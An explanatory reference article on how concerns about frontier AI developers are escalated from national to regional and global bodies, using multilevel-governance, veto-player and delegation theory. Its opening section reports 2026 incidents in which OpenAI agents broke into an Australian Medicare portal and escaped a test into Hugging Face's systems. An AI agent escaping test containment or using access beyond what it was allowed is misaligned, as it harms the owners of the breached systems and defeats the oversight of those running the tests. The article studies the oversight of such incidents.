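# How concerns about frontier AI development are escalated from national to regional and global bodies

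## What it means to escalate a concern about frontier AI

Escalating a concern about frontier AI means asking a public body with wider territorial reach to deal with a worry about a powerful AI model or the company developing it. Three events in 2026 illustrate the national, regional and global levels. In June, an agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The breach, which RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported after the prime minister disclosed it, remained mainly an Australian matter. In July, other OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the European Commission asked for details, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 23 September, the UN Security Council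 held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of developing them. The boundary moves as models improve, and institutions define it differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for parameters or computing power. It also covers specialised models, and the agents and robots that run on frontier models. The EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, adds a compute threshold by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations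 (single arithmetic steps). Developers can know in advance whether a duty based on such a threshold applies to them, while a capability test can catch a small model that does something dangerous but leaves each case open to dispute.

The words "the work of developing them" matter because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model comes to market, and some legal experts conclude that it does not cover such breaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed in part, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects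 the EU market. No court has settled the question. A definition of frontier AI that covered only products on sale would decide it in advance and exclude the breach that led the Commission to get involved.

A concern is a claim that a developer's conduct or model poses a risk or has done harm. Anyone can raise one, whether a regulator, a departing employee or a hacked company, and it needs no legal form. The term is broader than "incident", which the World Internet Conference reserves for events that have already had consequences such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real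 and imminent". His warning is a concern even though most of the harm it refers to has yet to happen.

A body's level is the territory it covers: a state or province, a nation, a region, or the world. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses "global governance" for all regulation beyond the nation-state, whether regional or worldwide. That suits a survey of rule-making, but an account of escalation needs to separate regional from global bodies, because the European Commission can fine a company and no UN body can.

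The levels also do not form a chain of command. There is no appeal from the Commission to the Security Council, and neither body supervises the attorney general of California. Tallberg and colleagues called the governance of AI a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear central institution or hierarchy, and that description still holds at the end of 2026.

A venue is a particular body where someone can raise a concern, and one level may have several. In the EU the obvious one is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The EU's financial supervisors may become another. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, they directly oversee technology suppliers that they consider critical to financial institutions, and they have designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No company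 that works only on AI is on the list so far, though Capital's *Companiile AI ar putea intra sub supravegherea financiară a UE* quotes an official of Ireland's central bank who expects one "sooner rather than later". The choice of venue changes what the concern is about, because the AI Office would ask whether a model is safe, while a financial supervisor would ask whether banks could keep working if the model failed.

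A developer's home state is the country whose law governs it, which for most frontier developers is the United States or China. Australia suffered the Medicare breach, and Australian law may well apply to it, but OpenAI's staff and records are mostly in the United States. A government in that position has a reason to turn to a regional or global body, either one with power over the developer or one where it can press the home state to act.

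### What counts as escalation

Escalating a concern means moving it to a body at a higher level and having that body take it up. Carrying a complaint from the EU's financial supervisors to the AI Office is not escalation, because both operate at the European level. A letter sent to Brussels is not escalation either if nobody there reads it. The definition does not require a formal complainant. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A journalist whose article prompts a regulator to act has escalated a concern just as a petitioner would.

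Four other processes are easy to confuse with this one.

Policy diffusion happens when one country copies another's policy. For example, Chile's congress might find a European reporting duty sensible and write the same duty into Chilean law, without anyone having passed a concern about a developer to another body.

Harmonisation means aligning rules across countries. A single ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery began to apply throughout the EU on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

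Notification is a duty to tell another body that something has happened, but it does not oblige that body to act. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about hacks by their models before the public knew, and an official left open whether anything more formal would follow (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

A referral is the formal transfer of a case from one body to another with further powers. For example, a Dutch authority would be making a referral if it traced a product's fault to the general-purpose model inside it and sent the file to the AI Office.

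Diffusion and harmonisation concern rules and can happen without a complaint against anybody. Notification and referral can carry a concern upward, but a notification becomes escalation only when the receiving body acts on it. In Virkkunen's account in ECO, for example, the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but still lacked an overall picture, so the AI Office went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

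### How far a concern gets

How high a concern travels is one thing and what comes of it is another. The outcome scale measures the second. It is this reference's own yardstick, which no institution uses, and it has five steps:

1. Received: the body has the concern on record.
2. Discussed: its members or staff debate the concern, and nobody owes anything afterwards.
3. Investigated: the body gathers facts for itself, for instance by putting questions to the developer.
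4. Decided: the body adopts a formal result, which may be an order, a fine, a resolution or a finding that the developer did nothing wrong.
5. Complied with: those whom the decision addresses do what it requires.

The Security Council's September meeting belongs at step two. RMF24 reported that it produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The Council had already discussed AI in general at formal meetings in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but returning to a subject does not by itself move it up a step.

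The Hugging Face breach is at step three in Brussels, though people use the word "investigation" loosely. Punto Informatico applied it to the AI Office's requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* classes such requests as a tool used before formal proceedings, and Virkkunen spoke of investigations as still possible. On this scale, an authority that sends a developer specific questions about an incident is investigating it. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month (carried in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026)). Even if the Commission opens them, the concern will stay at step three until it rules.

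An invented case shows how a higher body can be less useful than a lower one. Corvane, an American developer, sells a model in Europe, and an agent running on that model copies patient files from a hospital in Porto. Portugal's foreign minister takes the matter to the UN Security Council. All fifteen members speak, but the Council adopts no text, so Corvane has to do nothing. Meanwhile, an official at the EU's AI Office requests Corvane's safety tests and logs, setting a deadline and warning that misleading answers can bring a fine. The logs show that Corvane's engineers had seen the fault two months earlier and released the model anyway. With that on file, the company repairs the fault within a week, before any ruling. The concern got only as far as step two at the Security Council, but it reached step three at the AI Office, and that made the hospital's files safer.

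The comparison would change if Corvane had no business in Europe. The AI Office would then have little power over it, and a hearing in New York might be the most Portugal could get.

The scale ranks outcomes but does not measure the distance between them. A concern can skip a step, and a body can reach step four with a bad decision. The scale also gives little weight to discussion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called at the Council meeting for common standards for testing models and for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If states one day build such a system, the discussion will have contributed something that "step two" does not record. Readers who think that international rules begin as speeches will therefore have some reason to think the scale underrates the Council.

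### The main bodies in late 2026

The table shows what the main bodies can do with a concern about a frontier developer. "Order" means requiring someone to act or stop.

| Level | Body | Hear a concern | Request information | Order | Fine | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Attorneys general of US states | Yes | Yes, under state law | Through a court | Through a court | Companies |
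| Nation | US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, against unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly for breach of an earlier order or rule | Companies |
| Nation | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies |
| Nation | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | With the developer's consent | No | No | Nobody |
| Nation | AI Act authorities of EU member states | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AI systems outside the AI Office's remit | Yes, within the same remit | Companies |
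| Region | European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies |
| Region | EU scientific panel (60 independent experts) | Yes | Through the AI Office | No; can send the AI Office formal alerts | No | Nobody |
| World | UN Security Council | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it finds a threat to peace | No | States |
| World | UN General Assembly | Yes | Can ask for reports | No; recommends | No | Nobody |
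| World | UN Scientific Panel | Takes in evidence | No power to demand it | No | No | Nobody |

The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models are the newest in the table. According to Mondaq, they began on 2 August 2026, and national authorities remain responsible for most other AI systems. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum often given in press reports applies to banned practices, such as the sexual-imagery systems outlawed in December.

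The last column matters most for anyone deciding where to take a concern. Some national and regional bodies can bind a company. The only global body in the table with binding power is the Security Council, and it binds states, so a decision about a developer would depend on a government willing to apply it. Such a decision also needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, are both permanent members. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes the American position, given by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who told the Council that bodies like it should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme".

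The two home states, the United States and China, have an arrangement that fits none of the rows in the table. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Korea Times reported that before the summit in September, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. Other governments, such as Australia or the European Union, would have no standing in such a system.

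The number of AI initiatives at the regional and global levels is a poor guide to how much power bodies there have. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 from national authorities. The international initiatives include the OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, but neither lets anyone demand a document from a developer.

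The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a concern may have no official record, so anyone who wants to escalate it would have to rely on the developer's own disclosure, the victim or the press.

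## How authority is divided between levels, and what gives an international body power

The UN covers far more territory than the European Union but has less power over a developer, because states decide a body's territory and its powers separately. Research on multilevel governance is mostly about how states divide authority between levels. Related research on international organisations is about how much authority states give them, and on what terms.

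### Multilevel governance and its two types

In multilevel governance, bodies at several territorial levels share authority with one another and with non-state actors, and no single level has full control. The political scientist Gary Marks developed the idea in the early 1990s while studying the European Community's structural policy, which pays for development in poorer regions. In 1993 he described a "system of continuous negotiation among nested governments at several territorial tiers". *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) quotes that phrase and extends the idea well beyond European spending programmes.

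Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel governance*, define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. Most international AI bodies have no authority in this sense. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that fewer than a quarter of them had since worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and that the others faced no consequences.

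The usual argument for spreading authority between levels is that different problems suit jurisdictions of different sizes. A large jurisdiction can share the cost of expensive public goods among more people and take account of effects that a smaller one would push onto its neighbours. But it does badly when it imposes one policy on places that differ. Hooghe and Marks give the example of smog, which is a different problem in low-lying Los Angeles than on Denver's high plateau. Frontier AI gives reasons for both large and small jurisdictions. An agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a server anywhere, while a rule about chatbots in classrooms can sensibly vary from one town to the next.

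Hooghe and Marks distinguish two ways of organising the levels, which they call Type I and Type II.

General-purpose jurisdictions (Type I) exist at a few levels. Each handles many subjects, often with its own parliament and courts, and tends to last for decades. Jurisdictions at the same level do not overlap, and each sits inside a larger one. For example, Portugal lies inside the European Union, and both lie inside the United Nations.

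Each task-specific (Type II) body deals with one problem. Their territories and memberships overlap, there is no limit to their number, and governments set them up and close them as needs change. For example, seven overlapping authorities ran or planned public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 1970s, and metropolitan Houston had 665 special districts in 1992.

Most AI bodies are clearly either general-purpose or task-specific. National governments, US states, the EU and the UN are general-purpose. The EU's AI Office has a narrow job, but it is part of the EU and relies on EU law and courts. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, is task-specific, as are the network of national AI safety institutes and the arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fits neither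 type well because it covers most of economic policy but only for its members.

The nested kind makes it easy for someone with a concern to identify the next level up. The Porto hospital from the earlier example can turn to the Portuguese government, then the EU, then the UN. But an American developer has a different set of levels above it: a state such as California, the federal government, and then the UN, because the United States has no regional government above it. The EU has authority over such a company only through the company's business in Europe. Australia has no regional government above it either, so after the Medicare breach the next general-purpose body above its own government was the UN.

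Task-specific bodies are not ranked in levels, so a concern cannot be escalated from one to the next. Hooghe and Marks compare the political scientist James Rosenau's conception of this arrangement to M. C. Escher's lithograph of stairs that go up and down at once. The useful questions are whether the body's task covers the concern and whether the developer's home state is a member. For example, China did not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that 15 countries launched in 2020, so a concern raised there about a Chinese developer would have reached nobody with influence over the developer.

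Task-specific bodies also disappear. Hooghe and Marks report that of 1,063 intergovernmental organisations counted in 1981, only 723 survived the next ten years, while about 400 new ones appeared. The Global Partnership operated on its own for four years, then merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. A specialised forum may therefore disappear before a campaign of several years built around it is finished.

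When authority is spread across several bodies, those whose decisions affect one another have to coordinate. Hooghe and Marks adopt what they call Scharpf's law, after the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, which holds that as the number of affected parties grows, the effort needed to negotiate a solution rises exponentially and eventually becomes prohibitive. General-purpose systems limit this effort by keeping the number of governments small, while task-specific systems divide the work so that the bodies rarely need to deal with each other.

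That second method requires problems that can be handled separately, and only some problems in AI policy can be. Roberts and colleagues point out that UN talks on autonomous weapons and technical work on business risk management can proceed with little contact. The problems raised by a single frontier model are harder to separate. If an agent running on one copies patient files, the incident raises questions of data protection, cybersecurity and model safety at once, and a different authority may be responsible for each.

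### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level able to handle a matter well should handle it. Under the EU's founding treaty, the Union may act outside the areas reserved to it only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. If enough national parliaments object that a draft law fails this test, the Commission has to review the draft.

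The subsidiarity test applies to making EU laws, not to handling individual complaints. The AI Act already gives the Commission responsibility for general-purpose models, so the AI Office can look at a case without anyone first proving that Portugal is unable to handle it. The UN Charter comes closer to setting an order of escalation, because it requires member states to try regional arrangements for local disputes before taking them to the Security Council. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic, except when the Council takes enforcement measures.

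Any such rule involves a trade-off between effectiveness, which favours larger units with more resources, and democratic legitimacy, which favours smaller ones whose citizens want similar things (Scharpf, 1988, *The Joint-Decision Trap*). Subsidiarity is also harder to apply when the developer is foreign, because the lowest level able to deal with the matter may be another country's government. After the Medicare breach, for example, subsidiarity could have directed Australia to raise its concern with the US government before going to the United Nations. If the developer's home government is unwilling to act, this order leaves the affected country waiting.

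### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf's article tries to explain why the European Community of the 1980s neither moved forward nor fell apart. He compares it with West Germany, where the federal government and the states (the Länder) shared responsibility for matters such as university building and regional subsidies. He finds that in both cases central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that this agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

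The effect of a unanimity rule depends on what happens when governments fail to agree. When they are setting up a joint system, each can still act alone if talks fail, so they join only if they all expect to gain. Once they have a common policy, it stays in force until they all agree to change it. Even if circumstances change and the policy no longer serves its purpose well, one member can keep it in place if it prefers the policy to the alternatives on offer.

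Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which held food prices far above world levels and so produced large surpluses. Europeans paid for it through higher food prices and through the taxes used to buy, store and dispose of the surplus. Most observers thought the policy a failure, yet even the limited changes of 1984 required both the threat of a British exit and the policy's approaching bankruptcy.

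Pooling authority over a subject carries a second risk, because governments that do so often give up the right to act on it alone. If they then deadlock, the problem goes unsolved at the higher level, and governments at the lower level are no longer allowed to solve it.

No global treaty sets limits on frontier AI models, so a deadlock at the UN leaves national and European law untouched. Deadlock would keep outdated global rules in force only if states had adopted binding rules that a single government could stop the others from changing. This is a reason for caution about a hasty treaty. If a treaty included a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations and required unanimity to amend it, the threshold could remain long after developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

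The EU has become less prone to this trap since 1988. The Council of the EU adopted the AI Act by qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, so no single government could have blocked it, and none can block changes to it now. When Scharpf revisited the argument in 2006, he gave more weight to decisions that the Commission and the Court of Justice can take without a new agreement among governments. The AI Office needed no such agreement to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

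Even under unanimity, results depend on how governments approach the talks. Scharpf distinguishes bargaining, where each government compares the proposal with what it already has, from problem-solving, where a shared goal makes it hard to justify holding out. A sense of common vulnerability can encourage problem-solving, and he notes that it helped several small European states reach agreement at home. People who describe frontier AI to the Security Council as a danger to everyone are, in effect, trying to create that sense. But Scharpf suspects that talks tend to return to bargaining, and he sees a particular obstacle to problem-solving where a policy's costs are definite and its benefits are spread thinly. A limit on frontier training would look much like such a policy to the government of a country whose companies lead the field.

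### How each veto shrinks the room for agreement

In the 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players*, he argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of these actors rises or their preferences move further apart.

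In this invented example, governments are negotiating how many days a developer may take to report a serious incident, and the current rule allows 30. Each government has an ideal number of days and will accept any whole number closer to it than 30 is. Government A wants 15 days, which is 15 away from the current rule, so it accepts anything from 1 to 29. The table adds one government at a time, and all of them must agree.

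| Government added | Its ideal | Deadlines it accepts | Deadlines everyone accepts | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 days | 1 to 29 | 1 to 29 | 29 |
| B | 20 days | 11 to 29 | 11 to 29 | 19 |
| C | 26 days | 23 to 29 | 23 to 29 | 7 |
| D | 33 days | 31 to 35 | None | 0 |

If only A, B and C negotiate, they could agree on any of seven shorter deadlines. D wants a longer one, so once it joins, no change is possible and the 30-day rule stays, even though none of the four governments thinks 30 days is right.

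Adding a government does not always narrow the options. If a government with an ideal of 18 days had joined A, B and C, it would have accepted any deadline from 7 to 29 days, so all seven possible deadlines would have remained. The options narrow when a government's preference is far from the others, or very close to the current rule, as C's is. A small group that includes one such government can therefore find it harder to change the rule than a large group with similar preferences.

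The voting rule matters as much as the membership. If three votes out of four were enough, A, B and C could adopt any deadline from 23 to 29 days over D's objection. Drafting the proposal also gives a member influence. If the others could only accept or reject a proposal, A would propose 23 days and C would propose 26, and either proposal would pass.

The example leaves out trades. D might accept 25 days in return for something it wants on another subject, and Scharpf describes such package deals and side payments as the normal way out of deadlock. They can be expensive, and he notes that the West German federal government's share of total tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983 as it bought the agreement of the Länder.

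### Delegation and pooling

States can avoid vetoes by giving up some control in advance, through delegation or pooling. In delegation, they give an international body's own staff or organs the power to act, as with the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act. Pooling means that states decide jointly by a rule under which a single state can lose, such as majority vote. The three-out-of-four vote that would have defeated government D is an example.

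Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks use this distinction in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), which draws on a dataset of 76 international organisations from 1950 onwards. The dataset gives each organisation one score from 0 to 1 for delegation and another for pooling, based on its founding treaties, protocols and rules of procedure. The scores cover six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members who fail to pay, and making policy.

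An organisation scores higher on delegation if bodies that member governments do not control, such as a secretariat, can set the agenda or take part in the final decision, and if a court or tribunal can settle disputes. It scores higher on pooling the further its voting rule is from unanimity. The pooling score also depends on whether decisions bind members and whether each member must ratify them before they take effect.

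How much authority states give up to an international body depends partly on whether its decisions are binding. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so any state can be outvoted, but the losing state gives up very little because the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. States pool authority unequally in the Security Council, because any of the five permanent members can block a binding decision and none of the other 188 UN members can do so alone.

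Investigating an escalated concern, the third step on the outcome scale, usually depends on delegation, because reading a developer's logs takes staff with time, expertise and a legal right to request them. A formal decision can come from either form of authority. The scores measure written rules, so they don't show whether a secretariat with a strong mandate has the budget or the will to use it.

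### The powers a higher body can have

"International authority" covers several separate powers, and most bodies have only some of them. A state may consent to a power in advance by joining a treaty, or a body may have to ask for consent again when a case arises. The table deals with the second kind of consent, because a state facing an accusation has good reason to refuse it.

| Power | What the body does | Must the accused state agree at the time? | Example |
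|---|---|---|---|
| Set an agenda | Takes up the concern as formal business | No | Nine Security Council votes are enough, because the veto does not cover procedure |
| Demand information | Puts questions that the state must answer | No, if a treaty already creates the duty | The World Health Organization can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak |
| Inspect | Sends its own staff to a site | Not always in law, but in practice the state has to let them in | The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection |
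| Find a breach | Rules that the state broke an obligation | No | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find non-compliance |
| Refer | Passes the case to a body with further powers | No | The same board can report a state to the Security Council |
| Declare an emergency | Announces that a situation calls for an urgent response | No | The World Health Organization's director-general can do this over a government's objection |
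| Bind | Orders the state to act or stop | No, if the state accepted the body's authority earlier | The Security Council, after finding a threat to peace |
| Adjudicate | Settles a dispute by legal judgment | Yes, unless it accepted the court's jurisdiction earlier | The International Court of Justice |

International bodies are weaker than the column of mostly "no" answers suggests. Nearly every power in the table rests on a treaty that the state chose to join, and no treaty gives a global body the right to question or inspect a frontier developer. The Security Council could in principle order such an inspection under its existing powers, if its members agreed.

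A power can also go unused for decades. No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, even though the accused state could not lawfully have refused one.

Some of the weaker powers make the stronger ones easier to use. Putting an issue on the agenda forces governments to state a position in public, even though it obliges nobody to act. A finding of breach gives other states grounds to act on their own, and a referral can take a dispute out of a technical agency that has run out of options.

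The European Commission's position is different because it acts against companies. Its power comes from a law that applies to anyone selling in the EU, so it can send questions to OpenAI or fine it without US approval, though the US government can protest and apply pressure.

### Influence without the power to order

An international body that cannot give orders may still change what governments and companies do. In *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018), the political scientist Michael Zürn describes one way this happens, which he calls "reflexive authority". Governments follow a body's judgments because they think it knows more than they do, but they keep the right to check its work and stop following it.

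The UN Scientific Panel depends almost entirely on this kind of authority. If it judged that a type of model posed a serious danger, governments would find it harder to justify ignoring that danger. Roberts and colleagues warn that expert standing takes time to build. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, grew out of decades of scientific cooperation, and in 2024 Roberts and colleagues found no comparable history for AI. The UN created its AI panel in 2025, so the panel has to earn its reputation while governments are already asking it for answers.

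A government can also easily stop deferring to an expert panel. It can accept the panel's findings for years and then, without breaking any rule, reject the first one that would cost its companies money.

The other indirect method is orchestration, a concept Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl developed in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An international organisation that lacks the power to reach its targets enlists a voluntary intermediary and supports it with money, information or endorsement. The intermediary then tries to influence the targets. Unlike in delegation, the organisation has no firm control over the intermediary and can only encourage it.

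The work that followed the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI developers comes close to this pattern. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes how the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they are carrying out the code. The G7 supplied the political backing and the OECD supplied the staff and the method, but neither can compel a company to report. A report can still help someone with a concern, because it puts the company's description of its own safeguards on record, and others can compare that with what happened in an incident.

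Voluntary schemes tend to disappoint people who join them to change companies. Large technology companies and civil society groups set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. Roberts and colleagues note that the digital rights group Access Now later left after concluding that the partnership had not influenced its corporate members.

### Two objections to multilevel governance as a theory

Critics complain that multilevel governance describes how authority is arranged without explaining why states arranged it that way. Hooghe and Marks concede much of this in their 2003 article. They argue that spreading authority can be efficient, but say in a footnote that efficiency does not determine whether it happens. They write that a causal account has to address party coalitions, legal constraints, the influence of past choices, and identity.

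In their 2019 book, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks argue that the benefits of scale push states towards international organisations, while a people's wish to govern itself holds them back. States that share a sense of community can set up a body with an open-ended mandate because they trust one another to handle unforeseen questions, while states without it prefer a narrow contract. This fits AI fairly well. The EU wrote a broad law with its own enforcer, while the United States and China have discussed a channel confined to serious incidents. But so few cases are weak evidence, and rivalry between the United States and China would explain their narrower approach just as well.

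The other objection is that the theory generalises from the EU. Trein (2022) notes in a review of the research that work on how the two types of jurisdiction relate uses the EU as its example. However, Hooghe and Marks's 2003 evidence also includes Swiss communes, more than 35,000 American special districts and over 150 environmental treaties, and the later dataset covers organisations on several continents. These examples show that overlapping, multi-layered authority is common outside Europe, but not that strong supranational enforcers are, and a strong enforcer matters most for escalating a concern about AI. Most other regional bodies have less power than the EU, so it is a poor guide to what they can do.

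Trein also notes that some of this literature examines the assumption that moving power away from the nation state improves governance. That assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets in discussions of AI. A higher body may know less about the case than the authority below it. It may also let a national government pass on a problem that the government had the power to deal with itself.

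The concept of multilevel governance is best used to find the bodies that might hear a concern, while veto players, delegation and pooling are more useful for predicting what those bodies will do with it.

### One central body or many

International governance can range from what Tallberg and colleagues call a regime complex, in which institutions overlap and none is in charge, to a single institution with authority over the subject, as the World Trade Organization has over trade. People have disagreed since before ChatGPT's release about whether AI governance should move towards a single institution.

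Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the trade-offs of a central international body in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). It would have more political weight and would spare governments the expense of following many forums at once. It could also discourage forum shopping, which means taking a matter to whichever body is likely to give the most favourable result. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine demanding rules with wide membership. They conclude that a well-designed institution covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

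Roberts and colleagues argue against a new central body because states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and distrust each other's intentions, and because the international institutions that might help are already gridlocked and overlapping. They are sceptical of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", partly because the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They would instead strengthen existing institutions through common goals, better information-sharing and procedures for resolving conflicts between them. Their precedent is climate policy, which turned towards action at many levels after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed.

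The weakest step in their case is the claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable. They also describe the capacity to develop AI as highly concentrated, and they discuss American export controls on semiconductors, which would make little sense unless advanced chips were a bottleneck of some kind. The claim holds for small models but is much less secure for frontier training, which needs huge numbers of those chips.

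Kerry and colleagues see an advantage in having many overlapping bodies. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic finds another route if one connection fails, and they argue that parallel efforts serve as natural experiments. Their best example is the spread of ideas from the G7 to the OECD and on to dozens of other governments. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected points. Hooghe and Marks would see the same growth in connections as a coordination burden. Twelve bodies form 66 possible pairs, and each pair may exchange useful information or only add more meetings.

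Both papers are mainly about making rules, which many forums can do in parallel, but a concern about a particular developer needs a recipient with the power to investigate and some reason to use it. The events of 2026 lend support to both sides. The Security Council's September meeting ended without an agreement, but the Hugging Face case did not depend on it because the AI Office was already asking questions. Kerry and colleagues value this redundancy. However, the second route was useful only because the EU had delegated real powers to the Commission, which is a small degree of centralisation. Adding forums with no right to demand information would only add places where a concern could be discussed but not investigated.

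A narrower proposal would draw on both positions. States could leave standards and ethics to the many existing institutions and give one body the job of receiving reports of serious incidents and asking follow-up questions. That would be the kind of coherent task that Cihon, Maas and Kemp have in mind. It would also fill a gap, which Roberts and colleagues accept as a secondary reason for a new institution.

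It would still need the agreement of the home states. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to address the main risks, because so few places can build the most capable systems. Such a deal would have only three veto players, but their preferences may differ widely. In the reporting deadline example, A and D alone could have produced the deadlock.

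## How campaigners, companies and governments move a dispute to another level

A body with the power to investigate a developer still needs somebody to raise a concern with it. Political scientists have long studied who does this and why, mostly in disputes about subjects other than AI. Their theories can be tested against two recent campaigns about frontier AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appealed to the world's governments in September 2025, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies addressed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" to the US government.

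### Two campaigns and the answers they got

The Red Lines campaign began on 22 September 2025, at the start of a new session of the UN General Assembly. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026 the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed over 300 people and more than 90 organisations. The non-profits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign.

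The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organisers give examples, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch or building systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, but leave the final list to scientists and diplomats. To enforce the agreement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body that checks compliance.

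UN officials responded warmly to the campaign. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026)). In November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). But neither man can commit a government to act. On 22 September 2026, a year to the day after the campaign's launch, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks.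 The demand for red lines is at step two of the outcome scale, "discussed".

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days it had 1,324 signatories. The software developer Simon Willison noted that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the Red Lines call.

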